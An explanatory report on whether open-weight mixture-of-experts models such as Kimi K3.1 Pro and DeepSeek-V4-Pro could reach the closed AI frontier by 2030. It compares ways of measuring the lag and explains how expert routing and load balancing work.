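# Can open-weight mixture-of-experts models catch up with frontier AI by 2030?

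## What the question means and what a reader needs to know first

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose parameters anyone can download. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its output for a given input. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service that its developer or a partner runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are closed. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is open-weight.

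The frontier is the best model the public can use at a given date. In December 2026 that model is closed, and the strongest open-weight model trails it by about three months on the measure in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Nearly all the strong open-weight models use a design called mixture of experts, which makes a large model cheaper to train and run. The question is whether that design, together with the other methods open developers use, can bring their models level with the frontier by 2030.

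The answer matters partly because nobody can recall weights once they are public. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone with a copy of a model can keep running it and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The same freedom helps organisations that could never afford the hundreds of millions of dollars a leading model costs. They can, for example, adapt a published model to a minority language or keep sensitive data on their own machines. An open-weight model at the frontier would extend both the risks and the benefits to the most capable AI on the market.

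### Tokens, parameters and training

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. It computes which tokens are likely to come next, adds one of them to the text, and repeats. Each computation passes the input through many layers of simple arithmetic. The model's parameters are the numbers used in that arithmetic, mostly as multipliers.

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, a small component called the router sends each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. The parameters used for one token (the active parameters) are therefore a small part of the parameters the model stores (the total parameters). A dense model uses all its parameters on every token.

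Training begins with pre-training. The developer runs the model over a large body of text, trillions of tokens for a leading model, and after each batch a training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the true next token more likely. According to Bengio and colleagues, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Researchers count the work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per active parameter per training token, with two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, reports that DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its pre-training therefore took roughly 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

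After pre-training, a model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training. They usually train it on worked examples and then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from human raters or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Bengio and colleagues find that improvements since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

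### Open weights and open source

"Open source" has a stricter meaning than "downloadable", although people often use it for any model they can download. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also has a definition for AI. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the model, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Data that the developer cannot share may stay private if the description covers them.

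Almost no prominent model meets this standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases with the definition and finds that none includes the data recipe. A Swiss public consortium released the weights, data and training code of a national model, but that model is not near the frontier.

Licences for open-weight models can also restrict their use. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes the terms of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. A company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Willison credits Moonshot with consistently writing "open weight" rather than "open source".

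For a developer trying to catch up, the missing data and code matter more than the licence. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 can run it and train it further, but cannot repeat the training that produced it and gets only some of the knowledge needed to build the next model.

Whether a model is open also depends on its developer's decision to publish the weights, which may come after the model is available. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro from 23 October 2026 but kept the model closed for twelve days before publishing the weights on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

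### How the question arose

Open-weight models came within months of the frontier in less than three and a half years:

- July 2023: Meta released Llama 2, with up to 70 billion parameters and a licence for commercial use, but *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) places it below OpenAI's GPT-4.
- December 2024: the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an MoE model with 671 billion total parameters that *LLMs4All* rates level with GPT-4o.
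- January 2025: DeepSeek-R1 added large-scale RL to the same design and matched OpenAI's o1 in reasoning.
- July 2025: Moonshot's Kimi K2 passed a trillion total parameters, with 32.6 billion active, by the count in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026).
- First half of 2026: DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 1.6 trillion, and its developers, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), judged it three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning.
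- July 2026: Kimi K3 reached 2.8 trillion and, in the tests reported in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol overall.
- 4 November 2026: Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training.
- 1 December 2026: Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model built in-house, with 1.1 trillion total and 55 billion active parameters.

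Kimi K3's results undermined the broad agreement among Western analysts that Chinese models were at least six months behind, according to Bonik Barta's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. The list also gives a first idea of why the design matters. From Llama 2 to Kimi K3, total parameters grew fortyfold in three years, but the number used for each token grew by only about half, from 70 billion in the largest Llama 2, a dense model, to the 104 billion that Metro Libre gives for K3.1 Pro.

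### What "closing the gap" can mean

People who say that open models are closing the gap may be talking about the lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching some level and an open-weight model reaching it. Raschka measures it by counting back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a public closed model had an equal or higher score. Between open releases, the lag grows by a day every day because the best open score doesn't change. It falls to zero only if open models reach each new level as soon as any closed model does.

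They may instead mean the score gap, the difference in points between the best closed and the best open-weight model on one date. The score gap can shrink while the lag stays the same. Suppose closed models' scores rise on a test marked out of 100, and open models reach each of those scores exactly six months later.

| Month | Best closed score | Best open score | Score gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
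| 6 | 70 | 40 | 30 points | 6 months |
| 12 | 85 | 70 | 15 points | 6 months |
| 18 | 92 | 85 | 7 points | 6 months |
| 24 | 95 | 92 | 3 points | 6 months |

The score gap falls from 30 points to 3 even though open developers are just as far behind in time, because closed scores rise more slowly as they approach the test's maximum. More generally, if C(t) is the best closed score at time t and L is the lag, the score gap is C(t) − C(t − L), which is roughly the lag multiplied by the rate at which closed scores are rising. If closed models start to improve twice as fast and the lag stays the same, the score gap doubles.

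Something similar happens with real tests. In Moonshot AI's comparison, four closed and two open-weight models all scored between 91.0 and 94.1 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, Claude Fable 5 scored 53.3 and Kimi K3 scored 43.5 in the same comparison. Someone who looked only at GPQA-Diamond would conclude that the gap had closed.

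The score gap between closed and open-weight models varies even more in the results that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo. On GDPval-AA 1.0, a test of professional work, the best closed model scored 90.8 and the best open-weight model 89.0. But Claude Opus 4.8, from an earlier generation, beat the newer Fable 5.2 on it, so the test barely separates strong models from weaker ones any more. On Amazon's internal Ultra Long Horizon test, the best closed model scored 72.6 and the best open-weight model, Ergo itself, 20.5. Amazon designed and ran that test, which is a reason to be cautious about the exact figures, but there is less reason to doubt a fifty-point gap that favours its competitors. Because the gap depends so much on the test, a claim that it has vanished should at least specify which test was used.

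A business that buys AI may care about neither number. If a model does the job, a better one adds little, and the buyer can choose on price, speed or control over data. Open-weight models could therefore become good enough for most paid work while remaining months behind. Mozilla illustrates this with tasks measured by how long they take a person. It estimates that open and closed models could both do tasks shorter than eight hours, only closed models could do tasks of eight to twelve hours, and neither could do longer ones. Open models would reach the eight-to-twelve-hour tasks about four months later, so on this view the lag matters only for those tasks. The illustration is too neat, because the twelve-hour limit is the length at which Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time, and few employers would accept that. A higher standard of reliability would shorten the limits, but the reasoning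 would still hold.

What counts as "most paid work" also changes over time. As frontier models improve, customers start paying for harder tasks, so a model that could do most of the paid AI work of 2026 might do a much smaller share of the work of 2030. Because the question is about 2030, the share of 2030 work is the relevant one, and it is harder to reach.

### What "by 2030" means

"By 2030" means no later than 31 December 2030. That leaves just over four years from the release of Ergo, somewhat longer than the time between the releases of Llama 2 and Ergo.

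To have caught up by 2030, open-weight models would have to stay level with the closed frontier, or within a few weeks of it, through several release cycles. A tie that lasts only a few weeks would not be enough, because Mozilla observes that open-weight models come close and then fall behind again when a new closed model appears. The comparison is with models that the public can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so an open-weight model that matches the public frontier could still be behind those private models.

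### Open-weight, cheap and mixture of experts

"Open-weight" describes what a developer releases, "mixture of experts" describes a model's design, and "cheap" is unclear unless one says whether it refers to the cost of training a model, buying access to it or running a copy. Recent Chinese models have made the three terms seem almost interchangeable.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight dense model, took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train. A GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for one hour. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on weaker chips and achieved comparable or better performance. Its often-quoted cost of $5.6 million comes to about two dollars per GPU-hour, which is a price for chip time and leaves little room for salaries or earlier experiments.

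Kimi K3 is an open-weight mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, but few organisations could run it themselves. Its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison, and Moonshot AI recommends systems with 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run such models. Most customers will pay someone else to run it. At launch, Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* lists prices of $1 and $3 for Amazon's Ergo, another open-weight MoE model, so Kimi K3's output cost five times as much at launch.

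A mixture-of-experts model can also be closed, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was for its first twelve days on sale. Closed developers use the design too, so whatever it saves is available to them as well as to open-weight developers.

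## How far behind open-weight models are

Estimates of the lag made in 2026 range from about two months to about ten. They differ even for the same model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, was two months behind by one calculation and eight by another. The calculations use different tests and different rules for counting days, and the choice of tests accounts for more of the difference.

### How to compute a lag

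Calculating the lag requires a score, which can be the percentage of questions a model answers correctly on one test or an index that combines many tests. For a given level s on that score, T_C(s) is the date a closed model first reached it, and T_O(s) is the date an open-weight model first did. The lag at that level is L(s) = T_O(s) − T_C(s).

Raschka uses the Progress Index, a scale on which the testing company Artificial Analysis places the main language models since November 2022. According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company built it so that people could compare models from different years even though the tests keep changing. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, scores 337. Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level on 1 September 2026, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, a lag of 64 days.

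The same scores give a different gap if the end date changes. The gap is 52 days if counted to 23 October, when the model went on sale, and 93 days if counted to 3 December, when K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model. The shortest figure is the best guide to how quickly Moonshot's engineers caught up, and the longest shows how dated the best open-weight model was for someone choosing a model in December.

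The size of the gap also depends on which day one counts from. Raschka starts from the first day a closed model reached the level. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, starts from the last day on which the best closed model was not significantly better than the open one. The two rules give different results when the frontier stands still for a while. On Epoch's scale, GPT-5 reached 150.0 in August 2025, and the frontier stayed there until Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 on 18 November. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, scored 149.9 when it came out on 7 April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 took the lead and less than five months after GPT-5 lost it.

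Finally, scores are uncertain. Epoch estimates Kimi K2.6's score at 151.6, with a range of 148.4 to 159.3. To allow for this uncertainty, Epoch resamples the benchmark results many times, refits the index each time, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5 per cent of the refits. Under this rule, which is generous to open-weight models, Epoch's average lag for early 2026 is four months. It is six months if the open-weight model's central estimate has to be higher than the closed model's.

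### Looking backward and looking forward

The lag between a closed model and the open-weight model that matches it can be dated to either model's release. DeepSeek-R1 came out on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's o1-preview, and matched it on the Progress Index. A backward-looking analysis measures how old the best open-weight model's abilities are, so it records 130 days as the lag for January 2025. A forward-looking analysis records the same lag for September 2024, because it measures how long a new closed model will keep its lead.

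Most people probably want the forward-looking answer, but it isn't available for recent models. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368 on 3 December 2026, and no open-weight model had reached that level, so only the length of its lead so far was known. Leaving out such unmatched levels makes the average catch-up time too low, because only the quick catch-ups are complete.

Suppose closed models reach a new level every month, and open-weight models match half of those levels after four months and the other half after twelve. The average lag is eight months. But among the levels that closed models reached in the past eleven months, the only completed lags are four months long, because the twelve-month lags have not ended yet. Averaging only the completed lags would wrongly suggest that open developers had recently become twice as fast, a problem statisticians call right-censoring.

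Backward-looking lags avoid this problem. Each lag is measured when an open-weight model reaches a new level, so its full length is known and one can compare the newest releases with older ones on equal terms. However, this method leaves out levels that no open-weight model has matched yet. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* gave an example in 2025, using WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. Eleven months after o1-preview's release, open-weight models had still not matched it on those tasks. A backward-looking average would have left out this lag of at least eleven months until an open-weight model caught up.

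Backward-looking lags are also a poor basis for forecasts. In *Prediction*, Dborin used them to forecast that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind.

### What the broad indexes give

Epoch's latest figure covers 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch used the rule above to calculate the lag for the best open-weight model then available. The lag averaged four months. The average score gap was 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 7 to 11.

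Epoch compares those 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. This seems inconsistent with a lag of four months. The discrepancy arises partly because Epoch makes a generous allowance for error, and partly because its method does not count the more than three months that GPT-5 stayed at the top. A customer who measures by product generation would have put the gap at more than half a year.

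The average is also based on few models. Only a handful of releases advanced the open-weight frontier in those five months, including Kimi K2.5 in January and Kimi K2.6 in April, and Epoch's data had no score for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The average also excludes Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced seven weeks after the period ended.

By Raschka's more recent figures, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the frontier when its weights came out, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December. Ergo was the best American open-weight model, so an organisation that could not use Chinese models was nearly six months behind, about twice as far as one that could.

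Lags are similarly short on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's main ranking of current models. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) picked out from the 324 models in version 4.1 of the index the 23 open-weight ones that had beaten every earlier open-weight model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was 2.2 months behind the closed model it matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in mid-June 2026, was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4. Yaroslavvb warns that matching GPT-5.4 does not mean being close to the frontier, since GLM-5.2 scored 51 and Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

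### Public and private tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated much longer lags for the same two models. It placed DeepSeek-V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5.

CAISI's method comes from the statistics of school examinations. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. On its scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so under the formula V4-Pro has about a 7 per cent chance of solving a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

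V4-Pro looked much better on the tests DeepSeek chose. CAISI read those results as putting it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek's written assessment was more modest. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that DeepSeek compared the model's reasoning to that of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from November and December 2025. That comparison fits DeepSeek's estimate that the model was three to six months behind.

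The pattern was similar for GLM-5.2, which came out in June. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and the newer Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about level with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put both models four to seven months behind, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

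| Basis of the estimate | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own choice of tests | about 2 months | at most 2 months (coding) |
| Intelligence Index 4.1, from yaroslavvb | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| Developer's written estimate | 3 to 6 months | none |
| UK AISI, from NDTV | 4 to 7 months | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | about 8 months | about 6 months |

Estimates from CAISI and UK AISI deserve more weight than the benchmark results developers select, because neither institute sells a model and CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results. CAISI also included private benchmarks, where open-weight models tend to do worse.

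A comparison of 17 benchmarks from spring 2026 found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the eight private ones. It set a threshold at roughly every five percentage points on each benchmark and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross it. About 110 of these pairs were good enough to use.

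The usual explanation is contamination. The questions of a public test, and often the answers, end up in the text that models learn from, so a model can score well because it has already seen them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that developers can also prepare for a benchmark without copying it, by building many reinforcement-learning exercises that closely resemble its tasks. Contamination and this kind of preparation both raise the score by more than they improve the model, and neither helps as much on a test whose questions are secret.

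CAISI's two software tests are weaker evidence of this than they first appear. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of repairs to real programs, V4-Pro scored 74 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4-Pro scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, scored almost the same as V4-Pro on both, with 73 on the public test and 41 on the private one. The drop therefore need not be specific to open developers. PortBench may simply be harder, which would widen the gap between strong and weak models.

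DeepSeek's V4-Pro beat GPT-5.4 mini by three to seven points on CAISI's three public mathematics tests. DeepSeek may have prepared the model for public tests, or it may just be better at mathematics. Contamination probably explains part of the difference between the lags on public and private tests, but nobody has shown how much.

Faulty hosting could explain some of the rest. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret usually run a Chinese model through another company's service rather than the developer's own. If that company has set the model up badly, the model scores lower than it should, and this affects private benchmarks most. Faulty hosting is unlikely to explain CAISI's results, because CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce the developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond. Small differences in setup can still change scores, though. GLM-5.2's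 mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

Other errors also make the lag look longer than it is. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, which may have raised its scores there. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the closed models with some of their safeguards switched off, so they may have done better than the public versions would. Correcting for these errors would shorten the lag on private benchmarks somewhat, but only a large error could bring eight to ten months down to four.

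Kimi K3 produced the same kind of disagreement in July. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) found from Moonshot's own results that K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Claude Fable 5, then five weeks old, on 12. Taken at face value, those results suggest a lag of weeks. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi estimated the lag at four months or more, with a best guess of six, and expected K3 to do worse in practical use than on benchmarks. Raschka's figure of 95 days falls between the two.

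### How one closed release reopens the score gap

The score gap changes much more abruptly than the lag. On 28 October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index with version 5. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, a gap of 12 points.

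Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then took the lead, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 passed it with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The score gap to K3.1 Pro was then 19 points, more than 50% larger than in October, although K3.1 Pro was as good as before. Raschka's lag kept growing by one day per day, so whether the gap jumped that month depends on the measure.

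Open releases can close the score gap just as quickly. On 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Fable 5 at 60 and the best open-weight models at 44. Fable 5 was temporarily unavailable, and the best available model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 56. GLM-5.2 then reached 51, and a month later Artificial Analysis (2026) found Kimi K3 within three points of Fable 5. Before the end of July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that a new closed model, Claude Opus 5, had taken the lead with 61.

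| Date in 2026 | Index version | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | before 4.1 | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6, 54 | 6 |
| 16 June | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 44 | 16 |
| 17 July | same scale as June | Claude Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3, 57 | 3 |
| 28 October | 5 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 12 |
| November | 5 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 19 |

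The July and October rows include Kimi models whose weights Moonshot had promised but not yet published. The best model with public weights on 28 October scored 32, so the score gap was 26 points until K3.1 Pro's weights came out a week later.

Only rows that use the same version of the index can be compared. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put GPT-5.5 six points ahead of Kimi K2.6 in April. On version 4.1, the same two models scored 55 and 43, a gap of 12 points. When version 5 replaced 4.3, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Private questions or hidden answers made up 60 per cent of the new version, so the wider gap again hints at contamination. But IT之家 notes that Artificial Analysis also gave much more weight to agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Either change could have widened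 the gap.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest case that it is. They argue that a single long series is misleading because developers work on each benchmark until nearly all good models score near the top, and it then stops being informative. They therefore divide the history of language models into three eras and use different tests for each. Within an era, they scale each test so that the best result is 100, average the scores, and measure how long an open-weight model took to pass the closed model that began the era.

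The first era, early scaling, began with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 at release, against GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7, and no open model beat that score until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The reasoning era began with o1-preview in September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 came within about 12 points of o1-preview in January 2025, and an updated R1 passed it in May, 8.5 months after its release. According to Cloutier and colleagues, most experts date the third era, that of agents, from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Kimi K2.6 passed it after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time has halved with each era, which implies that it was about 17 months in the first.

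There are only three eras, so that conclusion depends on where the third one starts. GPT-5.2 came out a few weeks after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests, and open-weight models needed six months to pass it. If the third era starts with GPT-5.2, the lag fell from 8.5 months to six, a drop of about 30 per cent and well short of a halving.

The method also measures something narrower than the distance to the frontier. By the time the updated R1 passed OpenAI's first reasoning model, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were already further ahead. The result also depends on the choice of tests, since on WeirdML the same starting model was still unmatched after eleven months. Cloutier and colleagues write that their firm prefers Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their composite.

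One objection to their result is that closed developers now spend longer on safety testing, which delays their releases and makes open developers seem faster than they are. Cloutier and colleagues reply that such delays are not new. OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after it finished training. If Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they assume, Fable 5 followed about 114 days later. On those two examples the delays have become shorter, so they cannot explain the fall.

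The other measures point in different directions:

| Measure | Earlier lag | Latest lag | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 3 months (January 2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) | flat or growing slightly |
| Progress Index, from Raschka | 71 days (Llama 3.1, July 2024); 130 days (DeepSeek-R1, January 2025) | 95 days (Kimi K3); 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | shrinking since R1, flat since 2024 |
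| Intelligence Index 4.1, from yaroslavvb | 9.8 months (DeepSeek-V3, December 2024) | 3.4 months (GLM-5.2) | shrinking |
| 17 benchmarks | lowest around DeepSeek-R1 | 4 to 6 months public, 8 to 10 private | growing |
| UK AISI, from NDTV | 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) | 4 to 7 months (mid-2026) | shrinking |
| CAISI | 8 months (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 6 months (GLM-5.2) | shrinking, on two models |
| Cloutier and colleagues | 8.5 months (reasoning era) | 4.8 or 6 months (agentic era) | shrinking |

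Much of the disagreement comes from which model a series starts with. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 less than four weeks apart, around the turn of 2025. V3 matched a closed model from March 2024, and R1 matched one from that September. V3's lag is near the top of the range and R1's is near the bottom, so a series that starts with V3 falls, while one that starts with R1 can easily rise. Because the two lags differ by more than five months, the change in Epoch's estimate from three months to four is very weak evidence of a trend.

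The older figures are also the least reliable. Version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index consists of tests that were hard in 2026, and models from 2023 and 2024 score so low on them that their order is partly noise, as yaroslavvb warns. Different measures can also give very different lags for that period. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on the Progress Index, but on WeirdML it was the first open-weight model to match GPT-4, more than a year after GPT-4 came out.

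CAISI's earlier work is a rough check on its short series. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, then the best Chinese model, and found it weaker than Claude Opus 4 on agentic programming and security tasks. On a public set of security flaws, Kimi scored 50.5 per cent and Opus 4 66.7 per cent. Opus 4 was already five and a half months old, so the lag on those tasks was longer than that. This is consistent with the lag having stayed at six to eight months, and gives no sign that it fell rapidly.

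The two measures that show no fall in the lag, Epoch's and the 17 benchmarks, stop in spring 2026, before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were released. Most measures that include the summer's releases show the lag falling by a quarter to a half since 2025. It has probably shrunk moderately, to two or three months on the index most favourable to open-weight models and about six months on the government institutes' tests. No one has yet published a lag in months for Kimi K3.1 Pro on private tests, but its 12-point deficit on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, measured before Fable 5.2 was released, suggests that its lag on those tests would be longer than 64 days.

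A shorter lag also may not mean a smaller gap in ability. Thezvi wrote in July that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier open models had been, "but the months are denser now," meaning that closed models improve more each month.

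## How a mixture of experts works and what it saves

A mixture of experts (MoE) reduces the compute needed to train a large model, which is one reason open-weight models can stay within months of the frontier. In one controlled test, an MoE model that used 5 per cent of its parameters on each token matched a dense model trained with seven times as much compute. The saving appears to grow with scale, but it depends on having enough training data and is clearer for knowledge than for reasoning.

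### One token in one layer

Each layer of a language model has two parts. Attention updates each token using the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Both parts work on a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token at that point in the model. In Kimi K3, the vector has 7,168 numbers.

A dense layer has one feed-forward network, and an MoE layer has many, which are the experts that the router chooses from. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, describe the standard procedure:

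1. The router multiplies the token's vector x by a small matrix of learned numbers. This produces one score for each expert, s₁ to sₙ.
2. It keeps the k highest scores and ignores the rest.
3. It turns those k scores into weights that add up to 1. The weight of expert i is gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), where the sum runs over the k chosen experts.
4. Each chosen expert processes x, and the layer adds up their outputs, multiplied by their weights.

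The layer's output is therefore y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and the sum again covers only the chosen experts. Suppose there are four experts with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0, and k is 2. The first two experts get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two are not run for this token. Adding a thousand more experts would hardly change the amount of arithmetic, because the token would still go through only two.

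Many models also have shared experts, which process every token whatever the router picks. The layer adds their output to the weighted sum. According to Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 has 93 layers, one of them dense. In each of the other 92, a token goes through two shared experts and 16 of 896 routed ones, a sparsity of 56. The router in each layer makes a new choice, so a token passes through 1,472 routed experts in total. The router and the experts learn together, and any division of labour among the experts comes from training, since nobody assigns them subjects.

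K3 uses only 1.8 per cent of its routed experts on a token but 3.7 per cent of its parameters, because every token also uses attention, the shared experts and other parts of the model. According to the dimensions that Moonshot AI publishes, a routed expert takes in 3,584 numbers and has an internal width of 3,072. If it has three weight matrices, as experts of this type usually do, it holds 3 × 3,584 × 3,072 parameters, or about 33 million. The 896 routed experts in each of the 92 layers then hold 2.7 trillion parameters in total, nearly the whole model. The 16 that a token uses in each layer add up to about 49 billion, and the parts that every token uses hold the other 55 billion active parameters.

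Some layers can use a fixed rule instead of a learned router. In the first few layers of *DeepSeek-V4*, the rule picks the experts based only on the token's ID number.

### Keeping the load even

Unless training corrects for it, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. An expert learns only from the tokens it processes, so the experts that receive the most tokens early on improve fastest and are then sent even more, while the rest hardly learn. This problem, called expert collapse, wastes most of the parameters that the design was meant to add.

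The oldest common remedy is an extra penalty during training. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard version. For n experts, the penalty is n × Σ fᵢPᵢ, where fᵢ is the share of tokens expert i receives and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. If the load is perfectly even, every fᵢ and Pᵢ equals 1/n and the penalty is 1. If one expert receives everything, the penalty is n. Training then minimises the prediction error plus α times the penalty. α is hard to choose. If it is too small, the penalty has no effect, and if it is too large, the model learns to spread tokens evenly at the expense of predicting text.

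DeepSeek-V3 used a more direct method, giving each expert a bias that the router adds to the expert's score when it picks the top k. After every training step, the training program lowers the bias of overloaded experts by a fixed amount and raises the bias of underused ones. This method needs no penalty in principle, but according to Li and colleagues, DeepSeek got better results by combining the bias with a weak penalty. *DeepSeek-V4* keeps both.

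Kimi K3 replaces the fixed adjustment with a calculation that Moonshot AI calls quantile balancing. Each token uses 16 of the 896 experts, so under an even load each expert processes 1.8 per cent of the tokens. Roughly, the method takes the scores that a batch of tokens gives an expert, finds the cut-off that 1.8 per cent of them exceed, and sets the expert's bias accordingly. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that this takes a single computation and that Moonshot proved it can in theory reach perfect balance. The method also removes a setting that developers would otherwise have to tune.

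Developers split a batch across many chips, and the average of the chips' own cut-offs is not the cut-off for the whole batch. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) presents a way to find the exact cut-off without sending more data between chips as the number of tokens grows. This method balanced the load better than averaging, although the tests covered only one model size and one random starting point.

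Even a good method leaves some unevenness from batch to batch. Developers can give each expert more capacity than it needs on average, commonly twice as much, but then at least half the capacity goes unused. Tokens that still don't fit may skip the layer. Li and colleagues found that software that never drops tokens gives a small but consistent improvement.

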